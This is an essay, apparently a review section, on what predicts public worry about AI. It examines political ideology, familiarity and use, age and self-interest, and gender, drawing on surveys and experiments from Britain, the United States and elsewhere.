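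The researchers argue that conservatives are more sensitive to threat, so they see AI as riskier and trust it less. Consistent with this, conservatives saw more risk than liberals in a self-driving car but not in AI that recommends music. In another study, 417 people rated their trust in AI for 27 tasks, and conservatism predicted lower trust only for the tasks with serious consequences. Even for those tasks the effect was tiny, with each standard deviation of conservatism predicting a drop in trust of 0.04 standard deviations.

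Perceived risk from AI is nearly the same as distrust of AI, so we learn little about general sensitivity to threat from finding that one explains the other. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured general caution separately and found that cautious people were, if anything, more favourable to AI.

Castelo and Ward also tested whether conservatives would support AI more if the argument appealed to their values. They told 200 conservatives either that AI in healthcare would serve purity, tradition and patriotic duty, or that it would make care fairer. Average support was 6.23 after the first text and 6.26 after the second. If values shape views of AI, the first text might have been expected to produce more support, though 150 words may be too few to do so.

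In Britain, people on the right are more positive about AI than people on the left. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, placed people from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian using the British Social Attitudes scales. They asked how beneficial and how concerning people found eight uses of AI, then subtracted concern from benefit to get a score from −3 to +3. The table compares the third of people at each end of each scale. The last column is the R² of a regression that also includes ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education.

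| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Judging loan risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
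| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.04 |

Politics matters most where AI helps the state police people or decide who gets money, issues the left and right argued about long before AI. It barely matters for cancer scans. A question about "AI" in general covers all of these uses, so people's answers will depend on which one comes to mind.

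The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. Castelo and Ward mostly measured social conservatism, which is closer to the authoritarian end of the British scales than to the economic right. British authoritarians, like American social conservatives, were more negative about driverless cars than their opposites were. The British left and right gave the cars the same score.

The British left worried more than the right about job losses for all seven uses where the survey offered that answer. The gap was 18 points for robotic care assistants (62% against 44%) and 11 points for language models (48% against 37%). These questions concerned the jobs of care workers, police staff and drivers, so most respondents were judging a threat to other people's jobs. The left's extra worry is therefore mainly about others (sociotropic), as a difference in values would predict.

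The two sides nearly agreed on regulation. Laws and regulations would make 76% of people on the left and 70% of people on the right more comfortable with AI. Income and digital skills predicted this answer better than politics did.

### American liberals after 2023

Since 2023, liberals in the United States have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' concern has hardly changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026.

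If the two groups were the same size, ideology would explain

0.085² ÷ (0.525 × 0.475) = 0.029

or about 3% of the variance in concern between them, up from about 0.1% in 2023. The divide between parties looks wider. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. By the same method, party would explain about 6% of the variance between Democrats and Republicans. Independents were closer to Democrats, so it is Republicans who stand apart.

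Other worries cross party lines. In the AP-NORC poll from September, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from earlier in the year, 84% of Americans worried about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. The parties differed by only 9 points (46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans) on whether some technology would end the human race, a question that also covers nuclear weapons.

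Views of AI's economic effects seem to have divided earlier. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, used a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, which Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, dates to November 2023. The researchers asked who would win and lose from AI, then used latent class analysis, which groups people who give similar patterns of answers. The analysis produced four groups, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. Some people thought AI would help workers and lower prices. Others thought companies would use it to replace workers and that consumers would suffer too.

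These beliefs followed party lines and predicted which policies people wanted. The pessimists preferred to delay job losses, and the optimists preferred to help workers adapt. Ideas about how the economy works are a third source of the split between restriction and compensation seen in the experiments on personal stakes.

Democrats were not yet the party more hostile to AI on every measure. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, had 6,000 people in the same two countries compare generative AI with moving jobs abroad, varying how each affected jobs and prices. PoliSciData's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing* reports that people generally preferred AI, Democrats most clearly. That preference is hard to reconcile with a settled Democratic distrust of AI, though it doesn't show that Democrats liked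 the technology.

### What could have moved liberals

Job exposure is a poor explanation for the swing, because the mix of jobs held by liberals and conservatives did not change much in three years. Suppose liberals' jobs are 10 points more exposed than conservatives' on average (an invented figure). With the slope Anthropic found for fear of replacement, that difference would produce a gap of 1.3 points. To produce a swing of 20 points, the slope would have had to become about 15 times steeper. Exposure should also matter little for catastrophic worry.

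Values are not a complete explanation either, because a worldview is supposed to be stable. If egalitarians favoured AI in 2021 and liberals fear it in 2026, something other than their values must have changed. Kahan would say that AI has acquired a new meaning. He blames the climate dispute on the subject's "antagonistic cultural meanings", and he expects the risks that divide people to vary by time and place.

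This explains the swing after the fact, but it would have explained a swing among conservatives equally well. Cultural theory is better at explaining why opinion splits along familiar lines than at predicting who will take which side.

Party cues could have supplied the new meaning. Most people have little time to study AI and take their lead from politicians they trust. The Trump administration has promoted AI and opposed strict regulation, which gives liberals a reason to distrust the technology and conservatives a reason to play down warnings about it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, also from September 2026, followed a week of warnings about AI. American conservatives heard warnings too, but their worry did not rise above its 2023 level. Perhaps it would have risen if a Democrat had been president.

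Distrust of AI companies is the other likely cause. *Risk and Culture* suggests that egalitarians would fear an industry once they associate it with great private wealth. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review, quotes the view that perceived risk depends partly on trust, on who bears the liability and on whether people consented. Critics of AI companies fault them on all three. A City Journal opinion piece on polling by Echelon Insights describes one part of the left as hostile to AI over jobs, inequality, climate change and corporate power, and another part as optimistic about technology.

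If party cues explain the divide over AI, it should be widest among people who follow politics closely, as the climate divide is widest among people with the most scientific ability. It should also shrink or reverse if a Democratic president embraces the industry. If distrust of companies explains it, liberals should stay worried after a change of president, and left-wing people in other countries should have shifted in the same way.

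The figures could also reflect a change in who calls themselves liberal. If people alarmed by AI, or by the administration generally, have started calling themselves liberals since 2023, concern among liberals would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. This probably can't account for 19 points, but only a survey that follows the same people over time could rule it out. The divide is also either recent or dependent on the question asked. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

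### Differences between countries

Dreksler and colleagues warn against assuming that results from North America and Europe apply elsewhere. Cultural cognition, as Kahan presents it, is a theory of why people in the same society disagree, so the greater optimism in China and India does not by itself support it. He treats research on differences between Asian and Western ways of thinking as a separate subject, and he would not expect the same values to produce the same fears even in England and the United States.

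Expected gain explains the optimism about as well as culture does. Someone whose country has grown quickly for decades has seen new technology arrive with higher pay, and may reasonably expect the same from AI. A British worker whose pay has hardly risen in years has less reason to. Both explanations fit because fast growth and Asian culture occur together in the countries surveys usually compare. The educated city-dwellers who dominate Indian samples also have more to gain from AI than other Indians.

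Denmark is a useful exception because it is neither Asian nor fast-growing, yet its workers, like India's, were more hopeful for society than for themselves in Jacobs's survey. Its generous unemployment benefits could explain this, since in the standard model they reduce what a worker loses along with her job. A cultural explanation could be its unusually high trust in government. Comparing Danes who qualify for full benefits with Danes who do not would help to separate the two explanations, because both groups live in the same culture.

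## Whether using or knowing AI calms people

The third common explanation of worry about AI is that AI is unfamiliar, and people will calm down as they use it and learn about it. Use, self-rated knowledge and tested knowledge may each relate to worry differently, since a person can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, or feel well informed without being so. And people who grow calmer about jobs may not grow calmer about extinction.

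### Unknown risks and dreaded ones

The familiarity view draws on a 1978 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues. They had people rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. The ratings fell along two dimensions: "dread", which covered dangers that are catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening, and "unknown", which covered dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood by scientists or by the people who face them. Slovic developed the idea in *Perception of risk* (1987), and hundreds of studies have since used it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives a popular version, in which people fear a risk more the harder it is to understand, and a lack of answers explains widespread fear of new technologies.

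Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 risks much as the 1978 group had, and the same two dimensions appeared, but dread had more influence than in 1978.

Their published averages do not support the popular version. People thought the public understood the dangers of food colouring and food preservatives least, and gave both a risk score of 17, the lowest of all. They thought everyone knew the dangers of handguns and smoking, and scored them 77 and 56. Across the 30 items, dangers that people thought the public understood poorly tended to get lower average risk scores (a correlation of about −0.6). The correlation between dread and judged risk is about 0.7.

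This is compatible with the familiarity view, because respondents were judging the risk of death, and food colouring kills hardly anyone. People may still fear an unfamiliar danger more than its death toll warrants. But it suggests that learning about a technology has a limited calming effect on people who dread it. Nuclear power was the newest, least controllable and most dreaded of the 30 items, and only handguns scored higher for risk. An AI that escaped human control would also be new, uncontrollable and dreaded, and a person could get used to ChatGPT without dreading that prospect any less.

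### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, provided an early test. Surveys in the 2000s found that few people had heard of it, but that most people who knew of it liked it. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as awareness spread, a prediction that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

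In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) tested whether knowing about nanotechnology calms people, using a sample of 1,862 Americans. Among those who said they had heard "some" or "a lot" about it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But the people who had heard of it were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership, nuclear power and gay marriage. Hearing about nanotechnology can't have calmed them about mad cow disease, so something else about them probably explained both their calm and their interest in nanotechnology.

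The researchers then gave about 350 randomly chosen people a paragraph on nanotechnology's benefits and another on its risks. The other 1,500 or so read only a short definition. Everyone rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit.

| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Had heard little or nothing before | 2.51 | 2.51 |
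| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Information divided newcomers by worldview, in the directions cultural cognition predicts. Contrary to the familiarity hypothesis, it did not make them more favourable on average. Most of them had opinions before they had any information. According to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

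The division is small, though, and four worldview groups drawn from 350 people average fewer than 100 members each. Reading two paragraphs may also have less effect than months of reading. The evidence about who had sought out information is weaker still. Braman and colleagues name individualism as one reason people learned about nanotechnology, but they estimate that a white individualist had an 18% chance of knowing something about it, against 15% for a white communitarian. Education and sex mattered far more. Individualism alone can't explain the 34-point gap in favourability.

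The experiment shows that familiarity and calm can be linked without one causing the other. The same doubt applies to most surveys about AI. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Those who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on a seven-point scale of concern and 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI further, so use was linked much more strongly to support than to lower concern.

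These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for trust in science and for views on how freely Silicon Valley should innovate. So already liking technology probably doesn't explain all of the link, though a single question about science is a crude measure of someone's outlook. The concern scale averaged eight worries, including faked election clips, threats to one's job and conscious robots, so it can't show whether users were calmer about some and more worried about others.

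### Calmer about jobs, more worried about extinction

The Economic Innovation Group found that American workers who use AI are less likely than non-users to see it as a threat to jobs. But in an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the two groups were the same size, that gap would account for about 7% of the variance in concern among their members, which is large by the standards of this research.

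Frequent users were not simply more anxious people, because the two groups worried almost equally about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Age probably explains part of the 26-point gap. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older, and young people probably used AI more. But age alone could produce the whole gap only if nearly all the frequent users were young and nearly all the non-users old.

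Frequent users may also have thought about AI more. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, they were at least as likely as other Americans to support it, more likely to oppose it, and much less likely to be unsure. In early 2023, people who had tried a chatbot had seen a machine do things few had expected, which could make someone more hopeful about their own work and more alarmed about what later systems might do.

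More recent polls don't show whether this gap has lasted. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned about extinction by AI, but its article breaks down answers by AI use only for the question about AI's effect on society. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 51% expected a positive effect and 27% a negative one, compared with 26% and 47% among all adults. Since the 2023 users worried more about extinction, we can't infer weekly users' concern about extinction from their optimism about society.

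### From other people's jobs to one's own

Workers tend to expect more upheaval from AI for others than for themselves. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, written for the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, Ford (2026) asked whether using AI narrows that gap. He used Pew data from December 2022 on about 5,100 workers. Of these, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

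Ford defines the translation rate as how much more likely a worker is to expect AI to have a major impact on her if she expects it to have one on workers generally. He compared three psychological explanations for why the rate falls below 1, each with its own prediction about people who use AI heavily.

The first is *salience*, the idea that people give more weight to dangers they can easily picture. News coverage makes national job losses vivid, while a worker's own risk stays abstract. Using AI would make her own risk vivid too, so the translation rate should be higher among heavy users. The second is *motivated reasoning*, in which people look for grounds to believe what they would like to be true. A heavy user has seen AI make mistakes that she can cite as proof that it will never do her job, so the rate should be lower among heavy users. The third is a *fixed disposition* to think that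 bad things happen to others. People keep this habit whatever they learn, so the rate should be the same for everyone.

The table shows the predicted share of workers who expect a major impact on themselves, after Ford adjusted for age, industry, income and other traits.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect no major impact on workers generally | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Expect a major impact on workers generally | 48.7% | 59.1% |
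| Translation rate | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The rate is higher among heavy users, which favours salience, though motivated reasoning may still have a smaller effect. Ford also argues that if heavy users simply had more exposed jobs, they would expect a major impact on themselves even when they expected none on workers generally, and the first row shows no such difference. That row is a weak check because the share in the second row is only about a fifth higher among heavy users, and the same proportional rise in the first row would be less than 2 points, too little to detect reliably among its roughly 1,500 workers. Ford accepts that he can't rule out exposure without data on the tasks people do. He also can't rule out that workers use AI more because they already see how it is relevant to their jobs.

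The measures cause more trouble. Pew asked about a "major impact", which may be good or bad, but Ford treats the answers as concern. Other things being equal, workers in information technology were 16 points more likely than those in hospitality to expect a major personal impact, yet Kochhar's figures show that the IT workers were unusually hopeful that AI would help them. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks when Pew ran the survey, but more than a third of workers said they used AI several times a day or more. Most of those workers must have had other software in mind, and their answers may reflect how much AI they noticed around them as much as how much they used.

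Ford's result is therefore compatible with the finding that users see less threat to jobs. Heavy users are more likely to think AI will matter to them personally, and many expect to gain. Use also explains very little of the variation in who expects a personal impact. When Ford added it to his population-weighted model, R² rose only from 0.217 to 0.225.

### Giving people ChatGPT

An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose whether to use AI. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers told 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the other 537 not to, then asked everyone about their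 jobs, AI and government policy.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered three predictions drawn from the standard political economy model. They expected using ChatGPT to make people more afraid of losing their jobs, more negative about AI, and more supportive of social policy. Only the last prediction came true. Users were no more likely on average to expect to lose their job within five years to technology or to someone better at using it. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both to people like them and on balance. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

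Using AI made people less afraid in this experiment, so it probably doesn't explain why frequent users in the 2023 YouGov poll of Americans worried about extinction. Those users were probably different kinds of people to begin with, younger or more interested in AI. However, half an hour of office tasks may not have the same effect as months of use, and the experiment asked about "a serious threat to humanity", which is broader than the end of the human race.

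Support for social policy rose, most clearly for government help with training, even though average fear did not. ChatGPT users also placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues read this as sociotropic concern. They think people who have seen that AI is useful expect to do well from it but realise that others may lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and want the government to help those people. Self-interest should work through fear for one's own job, which had not risen on average.

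This reading is plausible, but the researchers reached it after their first two predictions failed, and they did not ask people whether they worried about other workers. Support for training could also be self-interested. The question was about training for everyone who wants to upgrade their skills, and someone who has just seen what ChatGPT can do may want that training for themselves.

The results for separate groups fit self-interest better than the averages do:

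- Among people without a degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone better with technology was 6% in the control group and 14% among ChatGPT users. The effect on policy views was also stronger in this group than among graduates.
- Among women, the same fear was lower with ChatGPT (7%, against 13%), and support for unemployment benefits was about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale.
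- Among men, the fear was slightly higher with ChatGPT (10%, against 8%), and support for unemployment benefits was about 0.3 points higher.

In each case fear and support for social policy moved together, as they would if people wanted protection for themselves. These comparisons depend on a few dozen worried respondents in each group, so some of the differences could be chance, but the comparisons are still a reason to doubt that concern for others explains the whole effect. Average fear can stay flat while some people grow more afraid and others less.

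### Using AI and understanding it

Half an hour with ChatGPT shows people what it can do, but teaches them little about how it works or where it might lead. Palm and colleagues cite research that comes closer to measuring knowledge. In German studies by Nadia Said and colleagues, people who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit in it. Michael Horowitz and colleagues found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and surgery by AI, but no more willing to support autonomous weapons.

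Self-rated knowledge is the easiest kind to measure but the least reliable. The nanotechnology researchers asked people only how much they had heard about it. People who like new technology may remember hearing more, or be more willing to say they have, so those who report knowing more could be calmer even if knowledge itself had no effect. Tests avoid this problem, but most people failed Battiston and colleagues' question about how language models work, and many regular users presumably would too. Tested knowledge also doesn't necessarily make people calmer or more likely to agree. In Kahan's climate research, the people with the highest scores were the most divided.

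Knowing the arguments about AI risk is different from knowing about AI, and it can increase worry. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the talk, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

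Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose between ranges that were mostly 15 to 20 points wide, and the median moved up by one range.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
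|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates changed most. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the event seems to have created the differences between them. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people. Those who had already heard the arguments may have settled on a view earlier, so the pattern doesn't show that expertise calms people.

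The audience was also very unlike the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably readier than most to accept its argument. Of the 129 who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave.

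Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, such as an audience for a talk by someone who thinks the danger is remote. Some people may also have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The people who rated their own familiarity did so after the hour-long talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known before it.

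## Whether the same things predict worry about catastrophe

Extinction would kill everyone, whatever their job, so self-interest predicts that worry about it should be common. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Self-interest can explain why some people worry more than others only through smaller differences, such as how many years they have left, whether they have children and what they expect to gain if AI develops quickly.

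### Who has more to lose

Young people would lose more years of life in a catastrophe. The table uses round figures for the years people have left and assumes that everyone lives exactly that long.

| Age now | Years left | Years lost to a catastrophe in 10 years | Years lost to a catastrophe in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Fast progress could also bring medical treatments, which matter most to people who can't wait for them. Suppose that rapid development carries a 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years and a 10% chance of a treatment that gives a 75-year-old ten more years (both probabilities are invented). If he would otherwise have lived two years past the catastrophe, he would lose 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 years on average and gain 1 year. A 25-year-old would lose 4.5 years on average and could wait longer for a treatment. A purely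 selfish pensioner should therefore want AI companies to move quickly.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of Americans thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% thought they should slow down.

The evidence on age is mixed. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 worried about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those 65 and older, which fits self-interest. If the two groups were the same size, age would account for about 9% of the variance in concern between them. But YouGov also found that older Americans were less concerned about human extinction in general and about some, but not all, of its other possible causes. A selfish person should worry less with age about anything that would kill everyone, although the difference would be smaller for a disaster that could happen tomorrow. And if people counted only their own remaining years, far fewer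 than 30% of the older group would worry about a catastrophe that might be decades away.

General worry about AI seems to follow the opposite pattern. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) reports that earlier surveys found more worry among older people, conservatives and people with less education. A study that used general worry to measure fear of extinction could therefore get the age pattern backwards.

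For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024, using separate scales for fear that AI will act against human control and fear that AI will replace workers. Neither fear differed reliably between age groups. The researchers, at Sakarya University in Turkey, recruited people through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population.

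Children could also give people different stakes. Chong and colleagues count family benefits as self-interest, and on that definition a 75-year-old with grandchildren has a stake in many decades to come. If self-interest explains worry, parents should worry more than childless people of the same age, with the largest difference among the old. Uğur and Dursun asked whether people had children but did not report whether parents were more afraid. Their data might not have settled the question anyway. Two-thirds of respondents said they had children and 58% said they were single, so if both figures are right, at least four in ten of the single people were parents. Some may have been divorced or widowed, but careless answers are also likely.

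Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups.

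People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Most of them presumably had no job to lose, so they were probably thinking of their families or the country. Non-parents ranked children second among the six themes, so concern for children isn't limited to parents. The 18-to-24-year-olds ranked extinction fourth, higher than most groups did, which fits the idea that the young have more to lose. But the messages about children concerned harms such as chatbots encouraging suicide, so they can't show whether parents fear extinction more than non-parents do. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public over AI, and what persuades people to sign a petition may differ from what worries them.

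### Sixteen concerns that rise together

If people worried about AI for reasons specific to their own circumstances, their different worries should be only weakly correlated. Clearer Thinking tested this in an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, which Travis M. describes in *What concerns people about AI?* Participants saw 16 concerns one at a time in random order, from deepfakes to the suffering of AI systems, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

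People who worried more about one thing tended to worry more about all the others. Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for many answers, found one dominant factor with about half the variance. Travis M. presents these as two separate signs of a general level of concern, but the second largely follows from the first. If 16 items all have a correlation of *r* with each other, the largest dimension accounts for

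(1 + 15r) ÷ 16

of the variance, and with *r* = 0.48 this is 0.51.

The general factor may partly reflect how people use rating scales. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, which would create correlations among 16 identical scales asked in a row. Uğur and Dursun found a similar correlation, 0.42, between fear of AI escaping control and fear of AI replacing workers.

Travis M. then tried to predict each person's average concern from twelve traits: age, gender, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism, social class, income, whether they lived in a city or the country, religiosity and spirituality. Together these explained 8% of the variance. Twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of 403, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted noticeably more concern, and both effects were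 small.

Uğur and Dursun reported almost the same figure, with age, gender, marital status, employment and AI use explaining 8.3% of the variance in general anxiety about AI, but the test statistic they give for that model implies about 4%.

In the Clearer Thinking survey, job loss ranked fourth among the 16 concerns, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain and could shape civilisation in harmful ways, ranked 13th. Both averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and many neighbouring concerns had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between job loss and superintelligence is smaller than their ranks suggest.

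None of the twelve personal traits predicted either concern well. Concern about job loss had no correlation stronger than 0.15 with any of them. Concern about superintelligence had one, a correlation of 0.20 with spirituality, which accounts for 4% of the variance. Age, education, income and politics did not stand out for either concern. Spirituality is closer to a worldview than to a personal stake, and Travis M. suggests that spiritual people may be more inclined to think about moral or existential questions.

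Participants also rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society, and 43% were more concerned about society while 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be as bad for each person as for society, so most of the 43% must have had other harms in mind.

The survey is a seriously limited test of self-interest because Travis M. did not ask about occupation or children. Its sample of 403 can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.14 but would often miss weaker ones. Clearer Thinking recruited participants through its own online platform, and 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. The survey also predates liberals becoming more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a recent divide that YouGov found in September 2026.

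The Clearer Thinking survey's 403 people should have been enough to show an age gap as large as the one YouGov found in 2023. The gap may have shrunk since then, or the results may differ because the questions did. Clearer Thinking asked about superintelligence that was "potentially" harmful, while YouGov asked about the end of the human race. Repeating YouGov's 2023 question and comparing the answers by age would show which explanation is right.

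### What headlines change

Reading a news story doesn't change anyone's stake in human survival, so self-interest alone gives little reason to expect it to change how much people worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that tested the effect of such stories on 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British.

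In the experiments, people were randomly assigned to read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. In the first and third experiments, people then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

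Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points (an invented figure), the effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would explain about 1% of the variance in a comparison of two equal groups. The headlines therefore can't account for most of the differences between people, although years of reading the news might have a larger effect than five headlines.

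Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Their second experiment gave this some support. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Judging by its reported significance, that result is compatible with a true fall of at most about 0.2 points.

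Chance alone does not explain the difference between the second and third experiments well. People rated one statement for each type of risk in the second experiment and several in the third. Those who see a list of harms may find it harder to forget the present ones. On balance, the experiments suggest that reading about extinction does little to reduce concern about present harms, at least for a few minutes.

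In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe but rated the impact of the two about equally. The paper describes people as fearing for their jobs more than for their survival, but the results don't establish this, because a person can worry more about a less likely event if it would be much worse.

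Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of catastrophe and present harms formed two separate factors. This can be consistent with the single factor in the Clearer Thinking survey, because two factors can be distinct and still strongly correlated. Only a few of the 16 concerns in that survey were about catastrophe, so a separate catastrophe factor was very unlikely to appear.

People can rate one worry higher without rating another lower, but public attention and research money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulation. When people have to choose between concerns, catastrophe ranks low, as in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered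 voters found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

These answers are hard to explain by self-interest, because a person who really expects AI to kill him has no more important issue. Respondents might think a catastrophe will happen long after their deaths, or that politicians can do nothing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They tested neither idea in their survey, but if people do avoid thinking about the danger, self-interest would have little effect.

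### Why women worry more

Many surveys find that women worry more about AI than men do. In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. On a ten-point scale, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points (an invented figure), gender would explain about 1% of the variance in answers.

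One possible reason for the gender gap is that AI threatens women's jobs more. The researchers attribute part of the gap to this, but Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did both in jobs that AI could replace and in jobs where it would mostly help. Job exposure therefore can't fully explain even worry about the economy. Occupational scores also leave out some threats to women. Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023) traces women's concern partly to personal security, since most deepfakes target women. That concern is a kind of self-interest, but it isn't about work or extinction.

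A second explanation is that women are more averse to risk. Magistro and colleagues measured this by asking whether people would accept a lottery gamble. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men and women who would take the gamble had similar views of AI, and that views differed by gender only among the cautious respondents. Northeastern University (2026) reports that women were more sceptical than men only when AI's economic effects were uncertain.

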